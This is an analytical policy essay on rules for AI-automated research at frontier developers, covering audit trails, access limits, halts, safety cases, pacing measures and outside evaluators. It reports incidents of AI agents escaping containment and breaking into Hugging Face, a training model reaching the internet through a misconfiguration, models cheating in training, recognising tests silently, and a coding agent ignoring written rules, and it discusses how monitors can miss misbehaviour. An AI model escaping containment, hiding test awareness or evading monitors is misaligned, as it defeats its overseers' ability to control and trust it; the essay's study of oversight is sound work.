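For each change, the company should record which model made it, who asked for it and why, which tests it passed and who accepted it. Otherwise, staff who discover that a model was misaligned can't tell what else it affected. In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for RL training. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under these guidelines, staff should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model's output, for example as training data or grades for other models, and undo the effects. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI recommends storing agents' transcripts where nobody can edit them.

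An auditor could check the records by picking an item from the current training data and tracing it back to a person and an instruction. Every large block of chip time should also match an approved project. Missing links or unexplained chip time would show that the rule was failing. Following the rule would mainly take storage and engineering, plus work to protect a very sensitive archive.

The reasons for a change are harder to record than the change itself, because an agent can write a plausible explanation for anything it did. It would help to store the person's original request separately from the agent's account of how it carried out that request.

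### Limits on permissions

Each agent should have only the access its task needs. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI then assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume, isolated untrusted code more strongly and cut standing privileges, meaning access that stays open even when no task needs it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

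The results of such break-out attempts and a list of what each agent can reach, and why, are good evidence of compliance with this rule. OpenAI reported that following it brought significant costs and delays to frontier research, and in August many workloads were still waiting for upgraded environments. The rule failed on 20 September, when a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet.

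IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once employees start using a model for their own work, they can give it access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and that OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring. A policy on automated research needs to limit access at this stage too, because this is when the model starts helping to build its successors. For example, an agent that runs experiments doesn't need permission to edit the system that monitors it.

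### Security of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Theft becomes more serious once models can do research, because the thief can then build more powerful AI without hiring a skilled workforce. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) adds that if an incautious state stole the weights, a later pause could become extremely difficult to coordinate. He asks for security that holds against both a well-resourced state and an AI company's own best models.

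Clymer and colleagues expect that level of security to take years of concerted effort and to go far beyond what leading developers do now. To show that it had reached that level, a company could hire skilled outsiders to try to steal the weights and report how far they got and how soon anyone noticed. A real theft might leave no obvious sign, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place. Staff should therefore treat unexplained access to the weights as a possible theft until they can rule it out.

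### Reporting incidents inside the company

Under its August 2026 rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a concern. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff who are unsure therefore have to stop the work, which is the right default. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. False alarms will also interrupt harmless work.

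Timestamps and unannounced drills would show whether staff meet the deadlines. Reports should also reach people who are outside the team that caused the problem and so have less reason to play it down. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's September guidelines call for regular internal updates during an investigation and let employees request the original transcripts. It would be a bad sign if outsiders learned of an incident before the safety team did, or if reports stopped while agent use kept growing.

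### Stopping and resuming

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development among the features of developers' policies. OpenAI has also built a system, Control Room, that can carry out a halt. IT之家 reports that it can cut off a research workload's further model output within 35 seconds of a stop command and does not depend on each team building its own switch.

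Restarting also needs rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. Tests based on the actual failure are a much better reason to restart than the passage of time. But OpenAI was judging its own repair, so a policy should also require agreement from someone who doesn't run the project.

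Through these halts, OpenAI lost two weeks of RL training on models meant for deployment in the summer, and 11 days of training and evaluation of its most capable models after the September escape. A second escape so soon suggests that the checks before the summer restart were too narrow, although this time monitoring caught it quickly.

Davidson also proposes that developers pause when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of software progress, unless strong protections are in place. His test is whether 18 months have brought as much progress as three years would at the 2020–23 rate. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic uses a different measure and baseline, so it doesn't establish whether the company has met this condition, but it is close enough to two that a company with Davidson's rule should be checking. If a company investigates a warning from a capability test and decides to proceed, he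 would have it revisit the decision every month for six months.

### Comprehension audits

A company could follow all of these rules without anyone understanding the research. Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. Their auditors choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training recipe or a finished experiment. The people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it, even if it consists of hundreds of agent runs. The auditors question them at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes, in a meeting like a thesis defence. The people being questioned may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

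To pass, the group needs at least one member who can adequately answer each question about the design, the behaviour of the code and the process. The group also needs good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results. Nobody has to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already understands. Auditors look for understanding the team had when it approved the work, so last-minute study shouldn't count.

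A team fails if it has one critical gap, but it can receive a conditional pass with a deadline if the gap is in a less important area. After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release and must roll back affected releases. The company should not punish individuals, so that they have less reason to bluff.

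Auditors can check only a sample of contributions, so audits are much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one dangerous gap. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

There is some evidence for the underlying problem. The paper cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which AI use impaired developers' conceptual understanding and debugging when they learned a new programming library. In the paper's own analysis of public AI projects from 224 organisations, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes.

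Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention, which is plausible, but reviewers may instead be spreading the same effort over more code. If output is 2.83 times as high and comments per line are 0.46 times as frequent, the total number of comments has risen by about 30%. (This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate.) Comment counts also don't measure understanding, and open-source projects differ from frontier developers.

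The main gap is that nobody has tested the grading rubrics in real use. Claude drafted the paper's two worked examples, which are fictional. In the proposed pilot, two full-time auditors would conduct at least 22 audits over about three months. This would take around 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting onboarding and system access. If the auditors found few gaps, the pilot wouldn't show whether the staff were well informed or the audit was ineffective, but it would show whether auditors agree with each other. The pilot also wouldn't bind the company. That seems right, since the method takes little enough time to try now but is too unproven to decide whether a release goes ahead.

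### Safety cases before training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to both developing and deploying models. OpenAI's September guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

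The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. If a new problem undermined the case, staff would have to be ready to pause every affected run immediately. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

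Suppose a company wants to continue training a coding model for another month. Its main claim might be that the model is very unlikely to cause serious harm outside the training environment during that month. A much simplified case, with invented results, could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach the live internet. | Strong models tried to break out for two weeks and failed. | By the end of the month, the model may be more capable than the ones that ran the test. |
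| If it got out, staff would stop it in time. | In replays of past incidents, alerts came within 30 minutes, and staff met their deadlines in drills. | A new kind of misbehaviour may not raise an alert. |
| Training does not reward cheating. | People and AI reviewers found cheating in fewer than 1% of sampled attempts. | Reviewers count only the cheating they recognise. |
| The model behaves the same when it thinks nobody is testing it. | It mentioned being tested in 1% of transcripts. | It may recognise a test without mentioning it. |

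Lermen cites results for Claude Mythos Preview as evidence of the last gap. The model mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of awareness in 29%. The first gap widens as training continues, so a case should expire at a set date or capability score, and the team must then gather new evidence.

OpenAI's guidelines leave out a large part of automated research. The Indian Express notes that they apply only to RL training, not to deployment inside or outside the company. They would not by themselves govern how staff use a finished model to help develop its successor. By 18 November, OpenAI had gone somewhat further by introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, including internal deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

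*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, published in the newsletter thezvi, judges that fully implementing the September guidelines would be a vast improvement but might still not be enough. OpenAI showed that it will hold back a finished model when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on deception and on staying within its authorised scope. A stronger test of the new process would be whether it leads to a veto of a promising run that no incident has already interrupted.

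### Can people oversee work they cannot read?

People can't keep automated research understood by reading all of the agents' output. Lermen projects that a thousand full-time readers, who could already get through only a tiny share of it, will be able to read less than a millionth by 2030 if computing power keeps growing at its recent rate.

People usually reply that AI can help with the checking, and OpenAI has some evidence that it does. When the company replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In the September escape, Business Today reports, the system raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The September result is more convincing because OpenAI had designed the new system with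 the July incident in mind. But both figures come from the company, and in both cases a model crossed a clear boundary, which an agent that quietly misreports a safety experiment may not do.

Lermen's deeper objection is that alignment research is still trying to produce a trustworthy AI overseer. Many monitors also rely on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but models don't always write down the reasoning they use. An automated researcher looking for efficiency might adopt model designs whose reasoning is harder to read. Clymer and colleagues would not let developers rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it.

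This objection seems decisive against handing the whole job to AI, but weaker against using AI as a filter whose error rate people measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests telling an AI system to subvert research in a controlled test and checking whether the company's oversight catches it. If reviewers caught 95 of 100 planted faults, the company would know roughly how often they miss faults of that kind, but not how often they miss kinds that nobody thought to plant. People would still need to understand the monitors and read a random sample of the work, including work the filter had passed.

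Even this smaller job takes human time, so a policy should specify which work a person must understand before anyone builds on it, and require agents to wait when reviewers fall behind.

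## Rules that limit how fast AI can improve AI

Making agents wait for their reviewers limits the speed of research, but the limit depends on how many reviewers a company employs. A company can also choose its speed directly. People in the field call this pacing, which means deliberately slowing or timing frontier development without stopping it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

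A policy could limit how fast AI improves AI in at least four ways. It could make staff wait before they use a new model for research, delay a training run, cap the acceleration factor, or reserve a share of computing power or staff for safety work. By the end of November, Anthropic had announced some version of each except the cap.

### Anthropic's announcement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines principles for legislation and describes what Anthropic has started doing voluntarily. The main new measure is a fixed waiting period after training, during which staff may not use a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Staff can still use the model immediately for alignment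 and security research. Anthropic is treating the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, at least initially.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. He credited the delay with helping Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*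 adds that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others, including leaders of capabilities research, will join them.

### What a waiting period costs

Two simple calculations illustrate how a waiting period works. They use invented assumptions and aren't forecasts.

Suppose that nobody can build a new model without help from its predecessor, and that building takes no time. Only the wait then slows the company down. A 14-day wait allows at most about 26 generations a year (365/14), a 60-day wait about 6 and a 90-day wait about 4. In practice, building takes time, and the longer it takes, the smaller the proportional effect of a wait. Adding a 14-day wait reduces the number of generations by about 7% if building takes 180 days (14/194), and by about 58% if it takes ten days (14/24).

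Staff can keep using the older model during the wait, so the assumption that research stops is too strong. Suppose they work at 80% of the pace that the new model would allow. They then lose a fifth of a day of progress for each day of waiting, which comes to 2.8 days for a 14-day wait and 15 days for a 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range. The last column of the table shows what happens if the older model allows only half the pace.

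| Waiting period | Most generations a year, if each needs its predecessor | Days lost per model, older model at 80% of the pace | Days lost per model, older model at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 60 days | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| 75 days | 5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 90 days | 4 | 18 | 45 |

For today's models, 80% seems reasonable and perhaps a little low. On METR's central estimates, even giving up AI altogether would slow Anthropic by only about 38%, and going back one model should usually slow it much less.

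The rule therefore delays research little now, but would delay it more as AI speeds up its own improvement. A company that trains four frontier models a year would lose about 11 days of research a year to a 14-day wait, using the 80% figure. If it trained twelve, and each doubled the pace of research, it would lose 84 days. This is an advantage because sceptics who expect no intelligence explosion should also expect the rule to cause almost no delay. But the company will have the most reason to drop the rule when it starts to matter.

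A fuller model gives broadly similar results. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports projections by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Keeping a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, roughly the total from five waits that each cause a 2.8-day delay. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high. The projection for the longer wait rests on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He supports waiting periods but would make them longer.

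The value of a wait also depends on what people do during it. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and some attempts to make the model misbehave, but METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit only in the upper part of Amodei's 60- to 90-day range. According to The Straits Times, Amodei defends the shorter wait on the grounds that it at least stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. It does, but that benefit is modest if nobody learns anything about the model in the meantime.

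During a waiting period, a company can still run experiments with older models, buy chips and hire staff. The wait limits how often a new generation of models can contribute to the next, but not how much each generation improves on the last. A company that could build only four generations a year would have a reason to put more computing power into each.

### Which models count, and when the clock starts

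Anthropic's rule covers models that advance the frontier, while Amodei's proposed law would cover those with "significantly greater capabilities". Neither phrase sets a numerical threshold, so a company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, and claim that none of them is covered. A rule could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed a waiting period, so that small improvements add up until a model crosses the threshold.

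A new model should be compared with the company's own models, because a developer that is behind its rivals could train a model that falls short of the industry's frontier but still greatly speeds up its own research. The test should include research tasks as well as a general capability score, since a model that is good only at writing training code could matter more than one that is better overall. If staff train a small model on the outputs of a new large one, the small model should have to wait too. Otherwise the company could transfer much of the large model's skill to the small one while still holding back the large one.

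"After training" is also ambiguous. Developers usually follow pre-training with months of further training, including RL, and save copies of the model along the way. If the waiting period began when pre-training ended, it could be over before the model was finished. If it began only after the last training step, and nothing restricted use before then, staff could do research with a nearly finished copy until the waiting period began.

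A workable rule would apply the ban as soon as any saved copy of a model was clearly better than the models already approved for research. The 14 days would begin only when the company had fixed the version it intended staff to use, and would restart if further training made the model substantially more capable. This would be inconvenient for a company that updates its models continuously, but such a company could also most easily avoid a ban that began only when training ended.

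### What counts as safety research

The safety exemption makes sense, because the wait is partly meant to let safety work get ahead, but it is also the easiest part of the rule to stretch. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the essay, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety and capabilities work. That would be a problem even for an honest company, because some work improves both. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it a better researcher. Finding the flaws in an RL environment that let a model cheat is safety work, but a model trained in the repaired environment will probably be more capable.

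Classifying projects by how their results are used seems more promising than classifying them by topic. If a team uses the new model to build a monitoring tool that goes only to the people who monitor agents, the project is safety work. If the same team's code, data or findings go into the recipe for the next model during the wait, the project should count as capabilities research. Someone outside the capabilities teams could approve exemptions before work begins, and doubtful cases could wait, since the delay would be only a few days. The policy should also treat generating training data, grading other models' answers and speeding up the chips as capabilities research, even when no researcher is asking the model for ideas.

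Even under this policy, a safety researcher who works with the new model for two weeks may learn things that help with the next one, and no policy can make that person forget them. Staff could also use the older model to prepare a backlog of capabilities experiments and hand it to the new model on day 15. The policy would be easier to keep if the company enforced it through access permissions, so that capabilities teams couldn't call the new model. The Tech Trenches piece gives a similar example from daily use of coding agents, in which an agent twice ignored a written rule that only a block in the code would have enforced.

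### Delaying a training run

Delaying a large training run is simpler because the company has only one start date to move. The delay also frees people who would have been busy with the run, and Anthropic says it used its delay this way.

Delaying a pre-training run slows AI progress by much less than the length of the delay. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay, without a stop to other research, pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The effect is small because nearly all other work continues. Staff can keep improving existing models with RL, testing new methods and using current models to write code. The delayed run can then use better training methods. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as they have recently, a run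 that starts six weeks late needs about 11% less computing power to reach the same level.

A company could also pass off an ordinary slip in its schedule as a cautious delay, since large training projects often run late. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But it reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a decision to delay pre-training for "more than a month" to protect its weights better. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. A policy could make future delays more meaningful by naming in advance what the company must fix before the run starts, because "until we are satisfied" is a weak condition, especially for a company with expensive chips sitting idle.

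### A ceiling on the acceleration factor

A ceiling on speed would cover all the sources of progress at once. Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, proposed this in March 2025 under the name "speed limits". A company would work out how fast it could improve its AI's overall capabilities while its existing safety processes still worked, and promise not to go faster.

He argues that several safeguards depend on time. As progress speeds up, a company has to repeat its capability tests more often and get outside approval for major decisions more quickly. Its staff have less time to discover dangers that nobody thought to test for, and a whistleblower may not have time to speak up before a violation causes harm. A speed limit would also reassure rivals who might otherwise feel they must rush to keep up.

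Davidson treats AI that could triple the 2020–23 pace of software progress as dangerous, though he doesn't give a number for the limit itself. At that pace, a company that used to take 12 months to halve the computing power needed to train a model would take four, so it would achieve three halvings, or an eightfold gain, in a year. He compares this with going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without using more computing power for training, but starting from a far more capable model.

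The ceiling does not limit the level of capability. If the limit were twice the old pace, a company could still make six years' worth of progress in three years. It could also stay under the limit by changing its baseline or its mix of tests. As with OpenAI's speed test, a breach would come to light only after the company had the models and methods that the extra speed had produced.

For this reason, a ceiling probably needs to come with a way to slow progress, such as a cap on the computing power available for AI research. Lifland favours such caps. So does felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, which argues that pauses don't give people the most time at the capability levels where they most need it. Diario TI reports that Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That would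 limit how far a company could go with its current safeguards, but wouldn't by itself stop the company from moving very quickly between thresholds.

Under Davidson's proposal, a company could raise the limit by adopting a new policy, or exceed it if complying meant falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". Most developers could name a rival they consider less careful, so how narrow the exception is depends on the evidence it requires. Requiring the company to publish that evidence before speeding up would help. Davidson ranks speed limits below strong security, protection against misaligned AI and outside oversight.

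### A minimum share for safety

The remaining approach is to control what the research effort goes into. Davidson suggests that once AI has greatly accelerated software progress, a company might commit to using more than twice as much inference computing power on alignment as on improving capabilities. Inference means running a trained model, so the rule effectively governs how the company assigns its AI workers. It excludes the computing power used to train models or serve customers.

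That would be a large change from current practice. Under the rule, alignment would get more than two thirds of the AI labour spent on the two kinds of work combined. In Anthropic's sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too large to be mostly a difference in definitions.

A minimum share for safety research slows capabilities research only if total computing power is roughly fixed, and the total is growing quickly. Suppose a company with 100 units of computing power raises safety's share from 20% to 50% while its total doubles, which takes about seven months at the recent rate. Capabilities research still grows from 80 units to 100. A cap on the absolute amount used for capabilities research would prevent this, but it would work without a minimum share.

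A company could also satisfy the rule without following its intent. Staff could relabel projects, or let thousands of agents run safety experiments that nobody reads. Much of the computing power in RL training goes into running the model to produce attempts at a task, so a company that counted all of it as training could leave a large part of its capabilities work outside the ratio. The share of staff in safety teams is harder to inflate quickly, because people are scarcer than agents, but it doesn't show whether those people have access to chips or any authority. The commitment Anthropic described in November is to transfer staff, with no minimum share.

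Davidson calls this the measure he is least sure about. His number is somewhat arbitrary, he doubts that anyone can separate alignment work cleanly from other work, and he thinks a high absolute standard of alignment might be better. He would also drop the commitment if there were consensus that the company had found an alignment solution that would keep working as models became more capable, or if the company demonstrably risked falling behind a less cautious rival that devoted less to alignment. These doubts seem right. Reserving a share for alignment work is a reasonable way to make a company prepare, but it doesn't control the company's speed well.

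Other proposals would give companies more choice about where to redirect their effort. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from the Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest encouraging companies that cross a risk threshold to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a much stricter version. One way it gives to enforce a temporary pause is to require companies to spend all their computing power on inference, so that their chips are busy serving customers and can't train a more capable model.

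### Would rivals simply overtake?

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how, every week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. This objection is stronger against stricter limits. Losing 2.8 days per model is unlikely to decide a race between companies, but losing 15 or more might. This is presumably one reason why Anthropic adopted 14 days for itself and wants the longer wait to apply to everyone.

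Much of the argument is about China. In his September essay, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese developers couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Chinese developers learn from American models, copy methods that have been shown to work and benefit from leaked ideas, so they would have less to follow if American developers slowed down. The article concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

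By that estimate and Lifland's, if Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, a two-month delay to full automation of AI research would use up roughly a third of a six- to seven-month lead, and the delay of three and a half to five months to the later milestone would use up more than half. The proposed waiting periods therefore seem to fit within the lead, but the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires would exceed it, and he concludes that international coordination is probably necessary.

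Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. If the implicit answer is "further", no lead will ever be large enough. A drafter who wants an exception for foreign competition should therefore state the required lead as a number.

### Delayed benefits

Slowing AI down also delays whatever good it would do. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. Amodei takes this delay seriously, having lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying an important treatment by two months would lead to deaths, and people who favour limits should take those deaths into account.

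The usual reply is that the world has barely used the AI it already has. Rodriguez thinks today's models could still transform science and medicine, and Semafor's *View* expects years of innovation from current capabilities if companies build enough data centres. This is a good reason to think that benefits would keep growing under a speed limit, but the limit could still delay any benefits that need models nobody has built yet.

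Limiting internal research has advantages over limiting public release. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between public and internal models would make it harder for society to understand the technology and react to it. Delaying release would also postpone the benefits to customers without stopping the company from using the model for AI research. A waiting period like the one Anthropic has adopted instead restricts the company's use of a model to build the next one, but lets it sell the model in the meantime.

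### Computing power that piles up

If a company stops training but keeps acquiring chips, its AI capabilities might jump suddenly when it starts again. People call this an overhang. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, describes how computing power, energy supply and talent can keep accumulating during a plateau, while policymakers become complacent and stop trusting those who warned them. He was writing about plateaus with technical or economic causes, but a deliberate pause could have the same effect.

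AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities for what happens after a company pauses. Progress may resume at its old rate, so that a three-month pause delays it by three months. Or the company may catch up to an underlying curve, so that progress is unusually fast after the pause and little of the delay lasts. The truth is probably somewhere in between. AI Impacts notes that the answer also affects whether a leading company loses its lead by pausing. It is therefore hard to argue strongly both that a pause leads to a dangerous jump and that it permanently sets the company back against its rivals. The jump would come from catching up quickly, and a company that does so hasn't lost much ground.

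Of the limits considered here, a delayed training run is the most exposed to this problem, because the chips and improved methods are ready when the run begins. Lifland's estimate of two to three days suggests that the company would make up most of the lost time. A waiting period creates only a small overhang, the backlog of experiments on day 15, because the company keeps using its chips and each wait is short. A long pause or a tight cap on research computing power would create a much larger one. A rule that imposes either should also specify how it ends. Raising the limit in steps, with new tests at each step, would be safer than removing it all at once.

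## Letting outsiders check that the rules are kept

Most of these rules govern what happens inside a company, so the company collects the evidence that it kept them. Even an honest company can overlook its own failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter for dangerous uses) that it had not noticed earlier. Short checks by outsiders have also found faults that staff missed. METR's *Updates* lists two from 2026. In one, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents. In the other, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both checks found several new vulnerabilities.

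### What a checker has to see

The evidence differs from rule to rule, and so does the kind of person who can judge it.

| Rule | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Usage logs for every saved copy of the new model, by team; the date the company fixed the final version; approved safety exemptions | Embedded evaluator, during the wait |
| Delayed training run | Chip schedules and actual chip use; progress on the problems the company promised to fix first | Embedded evaluator |
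| Minimum share for safety | Accounts of computing power by project, adding up to the company's total; a random sample of projects labelled "safety" | Auditor for the totals, AI researcher for the labels |
| Ceiling on acceleration | Benchmark scores for all internal models, released or not; records of training efficiency, computing power and headcount | Specialist evaluator who can also run tests |

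A small team could check fairly well whether a waiting period is being kept. Suppose staff open 10,000 sessions with a new model during the wait, all under the safety exemption, and 1% of them are really capabilities research. An evaluator who reads 300 sessions at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.99^300). But a random sample would probably miss a single session in which someone copied a large batch of training data, so the evaluator should also look at the biggest transfers out of exempt projects, and compare the logs with records of chip use in case some sessions weren't logged.

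When a rule reserves a share of a company's chip time for safety research, it is easier to check the totals than to check which projects count as safety. An accountant can confirm that the chip time recorded for all projects adds up to what the company had, but it takes a researcher to see that a "safety" project is mostly producing a better coding model.

Checking a ceiling on acceleration requires the most sensitive evidence. For its study of Anthropic's research speed, METR saw internal analyses, forecasts of a future model's results and records crediting progress to particular staff, according to thezvi. Ideally, a checker should also test the unreleased models itself, with questions the company has never seen, because the company could train on any it knew. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a "mutual privacy problem", in which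 each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. Evaluators who work on a company's computers probably have more trouble keeping their questions secret.

### What Anthropic promised and what METR got

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who has nearly the same continuing access to a developer's systems and staff as an employee. Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his pacing proposal on 12 September 2026. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, they would report incidents in real time, assess whether models are aligned and verify that staff follow safety protocols. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

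The early negotiations fell far short of that promise. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in the Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and one source said that its talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October.

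Anthropic announced its agreement with METR a week later. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic will generally try to share architecture details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. The six work separately from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, and those colleagues can't see their work.

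METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms are much better than those for METR's study of research speed, which Anthropic arranged earlier and separately. thezvi reports that Anthropic could redact anything in that study, and METR could disclose only what access it had, that material was missing, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. How much the new terms improve on this depends on what the categories cover. Infobae reports that Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and this is the evidence needed to check a safety share or an acceleration ceiling.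 If the categories cover it, METR could confirm that Anthropic had kept such a rule but could not show readers the evidence.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR has employee-like access. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September, but by mid-October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. A policy that promises "embedded evaluators" should therefore state their rights.

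### Whether OpenAI has matched it

Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would also expand outside evaluators' access, and the company later promised assessors "editorial independence". According to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI had not matched Anthropic by 9 October, when it said it was still finalising contracts and would announce details in the coming weeks.

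OpenAI has given outsiders access for particular projects. METR and Redwood examined internal records of the Hugging Face break-in and stress-tested the monitoring system. These are valuable precedents, but an evaluator who leaves after three weeks can't check that a rule is kept all year. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, summarising Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the break-in report and removed non-public data, though the researchers maintained that their main conclusions were unchanged. OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval over the full text of evaluators' reports and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

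### Who pays

METR can afford to work unpaid because donations fund it. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI provide access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

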